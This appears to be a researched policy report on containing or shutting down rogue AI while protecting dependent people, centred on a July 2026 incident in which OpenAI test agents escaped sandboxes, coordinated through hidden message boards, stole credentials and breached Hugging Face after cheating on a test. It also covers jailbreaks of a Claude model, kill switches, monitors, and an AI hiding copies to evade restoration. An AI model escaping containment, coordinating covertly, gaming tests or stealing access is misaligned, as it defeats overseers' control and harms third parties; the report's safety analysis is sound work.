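# Protecting people who depend on AI when a rogue system is contained or shut down

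## What does stopping a rogue AI mean, and who depends on it?

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control and against the intentions of its developer or operator. Stopping one can mean anything from cancelling a password to cutting off a region's electricity. The larger measures also affect people who have nothing to do with the misbehaviour, such as patients at a hospital that runs on the same model. A system's dependents are the people who would be harmed if it, or the infrastructure it shares, stopped working. Collateral harm is the harm that a stop does to people who are not its target. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, dates most of the directly relevant research to the preceding year.

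### Loss of control, containment and shutdown

"Loss of control" is a stronger term than "rogue", and its meaning is less settled. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international expert review, it covers cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. By this definition, a system can be rogue for a week without any loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets a lower bar, requiring only that there be "no clear path to regaining control". *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that even a chatbot that gets round one of its own guardrails has technically escaped control. It also describes a scale from the safety organisation Apollo Research, which runs from "deviation", or harm without national consequences, through severe damage that is hard but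 possible to contain, to permanent damage. The Safety Report's definition is the most useful for deciding what harm a stop could justify, because it reserves the term for events that might warrant drastic measures.

Containment means stopping a rogue system from acting or spreading. According to Gruetzemacher, a contained system may still exist, as long as it can no longer operate freely. Eliminating the threat is a separate step that must come before the restrictions are lifted, or the original danger will return. Shutdown is a narrower term for ending the system's operation altogether. An operator can also slow a system down or remove some of its abilities without shutting it down.

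Those partial measures work because of how AI agents are built. An agent is a model connected to tools that let it do things such as run code or send an email. The legal scholar Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, stresses that the model only produces a request. A conventional program, which holds the passwords and digital keys, carries it out. Whoever controls that program can stop the action by revoking a key or cutting a connection, whatever the model goes on producing.

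### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) calls this a "rogue AI incident". The label fits because the agents defeated the controls OpenAI had set up to contain them, and no human directed the attack.

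According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model must attack flawed software and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to see what they could do. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and was not supposed to have internet access or contact with agents on other tasks. But the agents could reach Artifactory, an internal service they used to install software. In May, during earlier training runs, agents had begun leaving notes for one another there and found a way to make Artifactory pass their requests on to the internet.

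On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents took down Artifactory. OpenAI's security team opened an incident the next day, blocked one route of attack, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the service. The rebuild also happened to wipe the agents' message board. The tests then resumed, and by 8 July the agents had made a new board by hiding messages in directory names and had regained internet access. On 10 July, one of them shared 14 working Hugging Face credentials that it had found exposed online. On 11 July, agents used previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, and by 12 July they had administrator-level access to parts of several server clusters.

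The motive for the break-in was very narrow. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that set. Most of the agents had already obtained the right flag by cheating, but they assumed in their reasoning that OpenAI's scorer would also check how they got it. It did not, so the break-in gained them nothing.

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack. The article draws on OpenAI's own inquiry and a parallel one by the research groups METR and Redwood Research.

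Hugging Face and OpenAI each stopped part of the activity. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's monitoring, itself partly AI, flagged the intrusion. Its staff closed the flaws used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials, without knowing whose agents they were fighting. This contained the agents only at Hugging Face. They kept running, and between 13 and 19 July they turned back to OpenAI's internal networks and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI did not begin stopping the test runs until an alert on 19 July. It later quarantined the main model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that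 Hugging Face had already done so.

Control was regained within weeks and with bearable losses, so the incident falls below the Safety Report's threshold for loss of control and probably in Apollo's lowest band. It still changes the assessment of what AI systems can do. In February, the Safety Report judged that they showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. By August, OpenAI was calling the incident a "warning shot" and saying its models could, without sufficient safeguards, find and exploit weaknesses across multiple computer systems.

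This was an easy case for people who depend on AI, though. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products, and Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. The model behind most of the attack was an internal research model, so nobody outside the company lost anything they relied on when it was locked away. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part on a smaller scale, in the same month that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public. If a released model had driven the attack, quarantining it would have cut off customers.

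### Three groups of dependents

Direct users are the most obvious dependents. During the incident, Hugging Face's staff wanted AI help in reading a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions. They first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. This was a refusal, not a shutdown, but the effect on users in the middle of an emergency was much the same. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines. They finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

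A second group doesn't use the AI directly but depends on an institution that does. Perez notes that the kind of agent that reads a calendar can also monitor a patient through a wearable sensor or send commands to industrial equipment. If a hospital relies on such an agent, the hospital is the customer, but the patient goes unmonitored when the agent stops. A bank's customers would be in a similar position if an AI system had to clear their payments. People in this group may not know the system exists, and the company that runs it has no list of their names.

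Perez also describes a hypothetical national case. An agent that allocates energy diverts power to its own computing and takes down the desalination plants that supply most of the country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants. Their capacity returns over days, and the population has no backup supply in the meantime. A real shutdown showed the same vulnerability in early September 2026, when a bloom of bacteria took out most of Israel's desalination capacity.

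Other people depend on the rogue system's data centre, network or power supply, but not on the system itself. Gruetzemacher's framework contains an AI by denying it the infrastructure it needs to keep running, which in the most extreme cases includes electricity. If the power were cut, someone on a ventilator at home would lose it even if no business in their district used the AI. Gruetzemacher warns that a loss of power infrastructure could directly affect life-support equipment for billions of people. That is the extreme case, but even a modest cut to a shared supply affects people who don't appear in any record of the AI's customers.

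### Why use is not dependence

Official statistics measure AI use. The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. In the latest results, reported in early December by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 25.0% of US establishments use AI and 28.2% expect to use it within six months. Use has grown quickly, as the share was still 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

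Larger firms are more likely to use AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculated from the Bureau's October data that about 41% of businesses with 250 or more employees used it, compared with 23% of those with fewer than five. The share of firms using AI therefore understates the share of people who work at such firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, puts use at 18% of firms around the turn of the year, but at 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

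These numbers are a poor guide to who would be hurt by a stop, because they overstate how much the counted firms depend on AI and leave out many of the people most exposed. For most of 2026 the survey question was whether the business had used AI in any of its functions in the last two weeks. A shop that generated one advertising slogan would answer yes, and so would a clinic that leaves its overnight monitoring to an agent. Losing the AI would only inconvenience the shop, but it could put the clinic's patients in danger before anyone noticed the outage. The survey also misses dependents that are not businesses, and those that rely on AI only through their electricity supply.

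A better measure of dependence is based on what a stop would take away, how long people can go without it, and whether they have a fallback. The tolerable outage is the time a service can be absent before serious harm begins, perhaps months for a slogan generator and minutes for the monitoring of an unstable patient. A fallback is another system, an earlier model or a manual procedure that can take over within that time. Users of a vital service with a working fallback may depend less on the AI than users of a less important service without one.

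There is weak, indirect evidence that businesses still have people who could take over if an AI system were shut down. Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) reports a Census supplement, collected between November 2025 and February 2026, in which 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed their total employment over the previous six months. If the people who did the work before are still employed, many of them could presumably do it again. But they may have moved to other tasks and lost practice at the old ones, and a hospital that has kept all its nurses may still have nobody free at three in the morning. The survey answers are also nearly a year old.

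Fallbacks can also fail together. A second supplier can't serve as a fallback if its product runs on the same model or in the same data centre that has to be stopped. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people who delegate work to AI may still be able to replace it, but institutions that share models or infrastructure may no longer fail in isolation. Hugging Face had a mild version of this problem. It ran into the same difficulty with the hosted models it tried, and a different kind of model, running on machines the company controlled, helped.

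### Stopping too little, and stopping too much

Perez uses the red stop button beside an escalator to illustrate the two ways of getting a stop wrong. In February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the foot of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and nobody pressed the button. He died ten days later. Pressing the button for no reason is also a mistake, because the steps halt abruptly and can throw riders off their feet.

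With AI, the first error is to stop too little or too late. OpenAI made this error in 2026. One of its teams had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant this was and let the tests resume after a partial repair. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on. A full halt on 5 July would have delayed some research on unreleased models, but without one the agents had another two weeks. Stopping too little or too late may also be the more common error. Perez had two language models classify some 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 retained for analysis, nothing stopped the system. That figure does not measure negligence, because it includes harms such as deepfakes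 and fraud, where often no one had clear authority to intervene.

The second error is to stop too much, or without cause. In a case Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A stop made for a reason can also be too broad. When the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the model from everyone.

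Even with a kill switch, like the one named in the title of the AI Kill Switch Act now before Congress, someone must still decide how much evidence is enough to use it. For any given quality of evidence, a lower threshold means fewer late shutdowns but more needless ones. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. The decision matters more when people depend on the system, because leaving a rogue system running may harm the same patients and households that a hasty shutdown would.

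Preparation can ease this trade-off. Gruetzemacher argues that officials are more likely to order a shutdown when it is needed if they know it will do only manageable harm, so measures that protect people who depend on the AI also make a late shutdown less likely. This seems right, though a less harmful shutdown is also easier to order on thin evidence.

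## How many people does each way of stopping an AI affect?

The ways of stopping a rogue AI range from revoking one password to destroying the electronics of a whole region. Wider measures usually harm more people and are harder to undo. But suspending a single account can cut off millions of people whose services run through it, and a nationwide blackout may not stop the AI.

| Measure | What it stops | Who else loses service | How easy it is to undo |
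|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending an account or credential | Anything the AI does through that login | Everyone whose service runs on the same account | Access can return in minutes, but services may take hours |
| Removing a capability | One kind of action, such as reaching the internet | Legitimate users of the same ability | Easy |
| Throttling | Rapid or high-volume activity | Users who need fast responses | Very easy |
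| Withdrawing a model | Every copy the developer runs | All customers of that model | Easy, if the developer keeps the weights |
| Closing a data centre | Everything running at the site | Other tenants and their customers | Hours or longer |
| Segmenting a network | Movement between its parts | Services that need both sides | Easy, but the AI may cross again |
| Cutting internet service | Copying and coordination between sites | Most people and institutions in the area | Connections can return, but losses from the outage remain |
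| Cutting power | Hardware without its own supply | Everyone on that part of the grid | Power can return, but deaths are permanent |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Unshielded electronics and parts of the grid | Everyone in the area | Damaged equipment needs replacing |

### Accounts, capabilities and models

Companies can already buy the narrowest measures. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from the software company MuleSoft. It lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or, in an emergency, a whole company's account, and it blocks the credentials the agent needs. If the operator halts one request, a user loses one answer, but halting the account stops every agent the company runs, including those doing nothing wrong.

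Suspending one company's account can disrupt services run by many others. In May 2026, Google Cloud, which rents out computing, wrongly suspended the account of Railway, a company that hosts other firms' software. TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026) reports that the suspension followed suspicious activity, and that Railway has more than three million users and about 10 million services and databases. Railway kept only part of its system at Google, including its dashboard and some of its network infrastructure, but Khanduri and De Arkland's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the outage spread to everything Railway hosted once its stored network routes expired. According to webhosting.today (2026), Google restored the account within seven minutes of Railway's emergency support ticket, but getting the services back took the rest of the night. The suspension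 was automated, so it closely resembles an automatic containment measure triggered by mistake.

Deleting an account is worse. In 2024 a misconfiguration led to the deletion of the cloud subscription of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, according to its joint statement with Google Cloud (UniSuper, 2024). The fund had about 615,000 members, according to Capital Brief's *Google accidentally deletes UniSuper's cloud subscription*. The outage began on 3 May, and the fund expected members to be unable to log in until the following Thursday. This was also an accident, but it is a good reason to preserve a compromised system instead of wiping it. On 5 July, for example, OpenAI took offline the software service its agents had broken into, but kept the storage.

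Revoking an AI's credentials does not work for long if the AI can make new ones. OpenAI found that agents had stolen the key this service used to sign its logins. On 19 July, agents running on a different model came across the key in leftover files and used it to make themselves administrators again.

An operator can also remove one capability and leave the rest of the system working. OpenAI at first denied its research containers all outbound network access, and later removed the compromised service from them. These restrictions presumably slowed researchers whose projects had nothing to do with the attack. Restricting a public model in the same way affects everyone who uses that capability, as Hugging Face's investigators found when commercial models refused to read their attack logs.

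Throttling, or capping how fast a system may act, disrupts people's services even less. Gruetzemacher lists rate limits among the safeguards for AI systems that interact too quickly for people to supervise. A throttled agent that monitors patients would keep working, although it might fall behind on a busy ward. Throttling does little against an agent that can do its damage with a single action, such as logging in with a stolen password.

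When a developer withdraws a model, every customer loses it at the same time, including the hospitals and banks that have built services on it. Even then, some copies may still be running. OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack, but it then found another version from the same family and shut that down on 29 July. OpenAI was searching its own machines, and a developer has much less control over weights that other people have downloaded.

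### The shared data-centre problem

Closing a data centre stops the AI's work there and that of every other tenant. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* gives the example of finance, where trading, settlement and risk systems may all rely on the same infrastructure as the AI. Many services can fail together, as in an accident on 20 August 2026, when at least a dozen of Google's products faltered for several hours in one region, Oregon, according to Google Cloud (2026). The affected products included databases, file storage and the system that controls who may access what.

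Closing a data center may affect the rogue AI less than most other tenants. Banks and other large firms pay for backups in several regions so that their software survives the loss of any one site, and an AI with copies in several regions has the same protection. When one site closes, traffic moves elsewhere, backup copies start up, and tasks the AI has already sent to other systems continue. A clinic that keeps all its records in the closed building would not have this protection.

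Stopping only the AI's own programs is more proportionate, but the operator needs to know much more about where the AI runs, which logins it uses and which other programs it can start. A-Team Insight warns that without this information, authorities may have to choose between leaving a dangerous system running and disabling infrastructure that supports many unrelated services.

Segmenting a network is a partial alternative. It cuts the links between parts of the network so that an AI in one part cannot reach the others. The machines keep running, so a hospital could still use any system entirely on its own side of the cut, but it would lose anything that needs both sides. Something similar happened to Railway's customers in May, when software hosted with other providers ran all night but nobody could reach it. Operators can restore the links quickly, but if they do this before clearing both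 sides, the AI can cross again.

### When nobody can find the AI

Containment harms far more people when nobody knows which machines the AI is using. Suppose it is running in one of ten data centres, each serving 200,000 people. If the operator knows where it is running, closing that data centre affects 200,000 people. An operator who doesn't know, and has to be certain of stopping the AI at once, must close all ten. Two million people then lose service, including 1.8 million served by data centres the AI wasn't using.

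Gruetzemacher expects the real jump to be larger than this. An AI that has moved beyond one data centre probably consists of many copies or cooperating agents, and these have probably spread to more than two or three sites. The next step after closing one building may therefore be to restrict a large part of a network. If the AI can't be traced to particular infrastructure, the disruption may have to be indiscriminate.

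The July incident shows how hard tracing can be. While attacking Hugging Face, the agents worked partly through a stranger's account at a storage service and partly through an isolated workspace belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. An outsider tracing the attack would have reached these account holders first. Suspending their accounts would have removed some of the agents' tools, but it would also have cut off two innocent customers and left the agents running at OpenAI. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, a week after the break-in ended.

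In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) examine what governments would need to halt dangerous AI work, both in planned restrictions and in emergencies. They think an emergency shutdown would be fairly straightforward if the AI is confined to data centres, but they are unsure that anyone could shut it down if it has spread to personal computers.

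Much of the preparation Barnett and colleagues recommend would help authorities know where AI can run. Governments could track shipments of AI chips, gather the chips into a small number of declared data centres and send inspectors to count them. They see no technical obstacle to tracking shipments or inspecting sites. Chips that securely report their own location are much further off, and the paper lists them among technologies without working prototypes.

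The kind of halt also matters a great deal to people who depend on AI. A ban on training new models takes nothing away from people who rely on existing ones. If a dangerous model already exists, a training ban comes too late, and governments have to restrict the running of models, which customers depend on. Barnett and colleagues suggest that a monitoring system might allow some verified uses to continue instead of switching the chips off completely. This could be the system's most valuable feature for people who depend on AI, but it would have to be ready before the emergency.

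Another proposal, from the Center for a New American Security in 2024, is to build AI chips that run only with a valid licence. Authorities could then cut off an AI's computing power without closing a building. Axios notes that versions of the technology exist but would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Shared hardware would still be a problem, because a chip without a licence stops for every customer whose work runs on it.

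### Three classes of response

Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes according to how much critical infrastructure they disrupt:

- Class 0 covers local measures, up to the closure of a single data centre. A developer can carry them out without outside help.
- Class 1 places serious restrictions on infrastructure, for example by shutting down cloud regions, disrupting networks or disabling autonomous robots.
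- Class 2 is a widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including electricity.

The boundaries between the classes are unclear, as Gruetzemacher acknowledges. The classes are also only a rough guide to how many people a measure affects, so planners who want to know who will be hurt have to separately count the people who depend on the system. OpenAI's response in July was Class 0 and did not affect its customers' service. Suspending one cloud account is also Class 0, but a suspension in May disrupted a platform with three million users. Withdrawing a popular model would also be Class 0, even if hundreds of hospitals depended on it.

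The framework also separates accidents from deliberate resistance. In an accident, AI systems might compete for electricity or money so fast that the competition spirals out of control. Breaking the connection between them ends the problem, so Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers that trip at a preset limit and reset quickly, like the rules that halt US stock trading when prices plunge. An AI that is resisting control can adapt to a short interruption, so officials should escalate in deliberate, authorised steps and hold each step until they have verified that the threat is gone.

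A circuit breaker's outages should be short, but they come without warning and some will be caused by false alarms. Gruetzemacher also wants breakers to disconnect the system if the breaker itself is compromised, which is safer against the AI but cuts off its users. Escalation leaves more time to warn people, but its outages have no fixed end because proving that an AI is gone may take much longer than stopping it.

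Gruetzemacher considers circuit breakers generally unsuitable for Class 2, mainly because a mistaken trip could itself be a catastrophe. A possible exception is when the AI has already damaged people's ability to order a shutdown, but even then the breaker should have an extreme threshold.

OpenAI's new procedure lies between the two approaches. When its monitoring flags dangerous behaviour, staff must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios. OpenAI is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert. Stopping by default makes sense for internal tests, where a needless pause delays some research. If the same rule applied to a system that monitors patients, an unchecked alert could stop their care.

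### Cutting off the internet

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, is the most detailed assessment of the most far-reaching measures. It considers an AI that has spread, or soon will spread, around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. Vermeer looks only at measures that might have global reach and that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone. He examines an internet shutdown, an electromagnetic pulse and specialised AI tools, and finds that none is likely to be reliable.

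An internet shutdown, meant to stop the AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies, would disrupt financial systems, traffic control, public safety and the industrial controls that run critical infrastructure. Without preparation, Vermeer expects "massive economic harm and significant harm to human well-being", depending on which functions fail and for how long, but doesn't estimate how many people would be hurt. Gruetzemacher writes that a few days without digital infrastructure could cause severe supply-chain shocks, so shops might run short of food even in places that still had power.

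The internet has no central switch, and Vermeer doubts that anyone could turn all of it off. Most of the large companies that carry its long-distance traffic are probably outside the United States. Physically disconnecting it would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, and satellites and private links would still be available. It might be easier to disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Most lookups would fail after about a day, once stored copies had expired. But that system exists mainly for people's convenience, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. This kind of shutdown might therefore hurt people much more than it hurt the AI.

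Even after a successful shutdown, people would have to clear the AI from every machine it had reached and coordinate the work without the internet.

### Cutting power and using an electromagnetic pulse

Gruetzemacher regards power as the most dangerous infrastructure to cut. He warns that Class 2 measures would probably affect billions of people by disrupting medical, food and water supplies, but his framework includes no calculation for this figure. The figure is plausible for a worldwide shutdown, since hospitals, cold storage and water pumps all need electricity. It is of little use for planning a cut to one city or one data-centre cluster, where the number depends on who shares the supply and how long their backups last. "Affected" also includes everything from spoiled food to death.

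An electromagnetic pulse could do similar damage and make some of it permanent. In the version Vermeer examines, the pulse comes from nuclear weapons exploded in space and creates high voltages in wires on the ground. The strongest effects cover a fairly small area, so he estimates that covering the contiguous United States alone would take 50 to 100 explosions. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the launches for a first strike and respond with their own weapons.

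Whether the pulse would disable the AI is also very uncertain. Ordinary buildings block part of it, and a metal-sided building without windows reduces its strength tenfold. The main targets, large computing facilities, may be especially well shielded. Long cables pick up more of the energy than short ones, and Vermeer thinks the pulse might work against the power grid even if it left the computers intact. That could cut off the AI's electricity, but it would also cut off everyone else's.

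Vermeer therefore requires that the attack do more harm to the AI's ability to achieve its goals than to humanity's efforts to survive. If the AI carried on through shielded robots, or restored itself from backups, people would have wrecked the computers, communications and power they needed to fight it. This is a sensible minimum test for any very wide measure, but a measure could pass it and still kill millions of people, because the test compares only what each side could still do afterwards. Gruetzemacher adds that a Class 2 shutdown is justified only if the threat exceeds the catastrophic harm the shutdown itself would almost certainly cause.

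Both papers consider smaller power cuts. Vermeer suggests that cutting power to a cluster of data centres or to a region would probably be better than an electromagnetic pulse if the authorities can identify specific targets. Barnett and colleagues mention partial grid shutdowns and pulse weapons only as last resorts that need more research.

### Using AI against AI

Vermeer's third option might spare the infrastructure. One version, which he calls "digital vermin", would copy itself from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. It would run on other people's computers, so a hospital's software could also have to compete with it for processing power. Vermeer would ideally include an off switch, but he treats it as optional because the rogue AI might find and use it. Without one, the vermin could keep disrupting computers after the emergency.

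The other version is a "hunter/killer" AI, which would look for copies of the rogue system and delete them. It could run on whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to rely on scattered devices for computing power. But it might lose if tightly controlled, and giving it enough independence to win might create a second rogue AI. Vermeer considers such tools more promising than a pulse or an internet shutdown, but they remain highly speculative. Gruetzemacher would use them mainly after containment, because they can't immediately cut the rogue AI off from the infrastructure it needs.

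### Restoring service

Lifting a measure that affects many people is also risky, because the AI may have prepared for it. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that hides pieces of itself on ordinary people's devices, along with a small program that monitors the news. When reports suggest that the restrictions are easing, the program reassembles the AI. The reassembled AI would run slowly, but it would have learned from its first defeat.

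Restoring services in stages would reduce this danger. Data centres could restart in a restricted mode that allowed only diagnostic checks. Power could return while networks stayed disconnected, which would bring back heating and refrigeration well before online payments. Replacing all the network and computing equipment would be safest, but Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would do this unless the AI had already caused nearly existential damage. Searching for hidden copies would prolong the outage and add to the harm it caused.

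## What has happened when AI services were suddenly withdrawn?

Since 2023, companies and governments have abruptly withdrawn several AI services, and researchers have measured the effects on some users. None of these services had gone rogue, but the cases are the best direct evidence of what users lose when an AI disappears. Most of the measured losses at work were small, largely because people had alternatives.

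### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It was the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, but with much stronger safeguards. Only selected organisations could use Mythos 5, mainly to defend computer systems. Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees.

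The order allowed US citizens to keep using the models, but they lost access too because it took effect immediately and, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

The government may have wanted this outcome. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) cites an unnamed US official who said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night after realising the models would have to go offline. According to the official, Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If the account is right, a working nationality check might not have helped American users, because the government could have issued a broader order.

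The government feared that people would misuse the models. Amazon researchers had found prompts that got around Fable's safeguards and led it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited one. *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* (Willing, 2026) quotes the White House adviser David Sacks, who argued that failed guardrails would give people who might misuse them access to Mythos's hacking abilities. Anthropic later found in tests that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. If those results are reliable, the withdrawal took a service away from customers but gave the public very little protection, since the other models stayed online.

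### How much notice users had

Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic received. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a company source who said the government phoned at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down, without explaining the threat. An administration official said talks had already gone on for hours that morning. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m.

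Customers had less time than Anthropic did. Willison (2026), a programmer, ran a script that sent Fable a greeting every minute. The script got a reply just before 9:58 p.m. and an error a minute later, which puts the cut-off less than five hours after the written order. The order arrived at 10:21 on Friday night in London, so staff at a British office could have gone home with the model working and found it gone on Monday.

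Users were asked in the error message to switch to Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that the order did not affect. Fable had already been passing some sensitive requests to Opus 4.8, so part of the fallback was in use before the withdrawal.

### What disruption researchers found

The best measurement comes from software development. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 developers who had used Fable during its first three days. She counted their pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) and checked whether each was merged, or accepted, within seven days. To separate the effect of losing Fable from other changes over the same weeks, she compared these developers with 8,908 others who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable.

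Most of the developers switched to Opus 4.8, as the error message suggested. Fable's share of their pull requests fell from 82.3% to 0.9%, while Opus 4.8 accounted for 74.6%. Their merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable than without it, but the 95% confidence interval was from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher, so the true effect could be zero. They also did not slow down, opening an average of 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before Fable's release. Opus 4.8 had scored almost 11 points lower than Fable on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of coding ability, but Hua suspects that it could already do the work developers usually give an AI.

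Merge rates are a crude measure of disruption, though. Developers merged their own work in 95% of the accepted pull requests in a sample of 2,019, usually without anyone else's approval. A developer who spent hours fixing code that Fable would have got right the first time would look the same in these data as one who lost nothing. Merge rates were also above 90% before Fable's release, which left little room for improvement. One of Hua's alternative analyses, which gave every developer equal weight and included all their pull requests, did find a statistically significant benefit of 3.6 points from Fable.

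After Fable returned, only 26.9% of the same developers' pull requests named it. Many of the developers may not have missed it much, but cost could also explain the low share, because Anthropic charged users on many of its plans separately for Fable from 8 July, a week after the model came back.

There is much less evidence of harm outside software development. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) describes an open letter in which nearly 150 security leaders asked the government to reverse the order. They were predicting that companies would remove abilities defenders need from future models, not reporting attacks that had succeeded in June. The British MP Alistair Carns wrote that hospitals had been piloting the model when it was withdrawn. Willing quotes him but reports no harm to patients, and hospitals that were only piloting the model had presumably kept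 their previous way of working.

Fable had been public for three days, which is long enough to try a model but not to retrain staff around it, dismiss the people it replaces or forget how to do the work. The case therefore shows that users can cope with losing a new model when its predecessor is still running, but it provides very little evidence about deep dependence. The law firm Mishcon de Reya asks in *Who pulls the plug* (2026) what would happen to a business that had built such a model into its core processes and then lost it at 48 hours' notice or less. It adds that most contracts with AI providers let the provider suspend service to comply with regulation, so the customer may have little legal remedy.

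### Who regained access first

The models came back in stages. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anthropic said these institutions "operate and defend critical infrastructure" (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after it was withdrawn.

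The more dangerous model, Mythos, therefore came back first. This made sense because Mythos had a short list of known users, while Fable was open to the public. The permission also covered the listed institutions' foreign employees, so Anthropic no longer needed to know each user's nationality, the problem that had caused the complete withdrawal. It only needed to know which organisation they worked for. If someone had drawn up a list like this before 12 June, some important users could have stayed connected from the start.

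But the list did not rank people by how badly they needed the model. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to Mythos earlier in June. When Fable's return was announced on 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating access for other American and foreign partners, so a foreign hospital or power company would have had to wait, however urgent its case.

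Perez points out that Fable's return was a structured reopening based on evidence, and that existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect this stage. According to the official who spoke to Axios, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency judged Anthropic's first fixes inadequate and asked for more. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and sends them to Opus 4.8, so Fable was slightly less useful after its return than before.

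### Italy's ChatGPT ban

A broader withdrawal began in Italy three years earlier, on 1 April 2023, when the country's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The ban lasted until late April. ChatGPT had been public for four months, so people had had longer to get used to it than to Fable.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), an early draft, reports the most alarming result, a 50% fall in developers' output. The figure covers only software releases, meaning finished versions that other people can download. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile, about 2.4% published a release on a typical day, and the ban reduced this by 1.2 percentage points over the first two working days. The fall had disappeared by the third working day. Broader measures of these users' activity did not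 change significantly, and neither did any measure among users who listed no organisation.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced the draft a year later. It compared more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the four after it, and found no significant effect on overall output. Less experienced Italian users were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban, and more of their proposed changes were accepted. Experienced users' overall output held steady, but they resolved somewhat fewer issues (bug reports and other routine tasks).

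One explanation is that ChatGPT in 2023 gave beginners wrong answers, which they spent time trying to use. Another is that it distracted them. Kreitmeir and Raschky couldn't tell which, because they had no data on how people used the chatbot. Their measure of experience was also rough, because it counted anyone who had opened a GitHub account in 2017 or later as less experienced, including veteran programmers who joined late.

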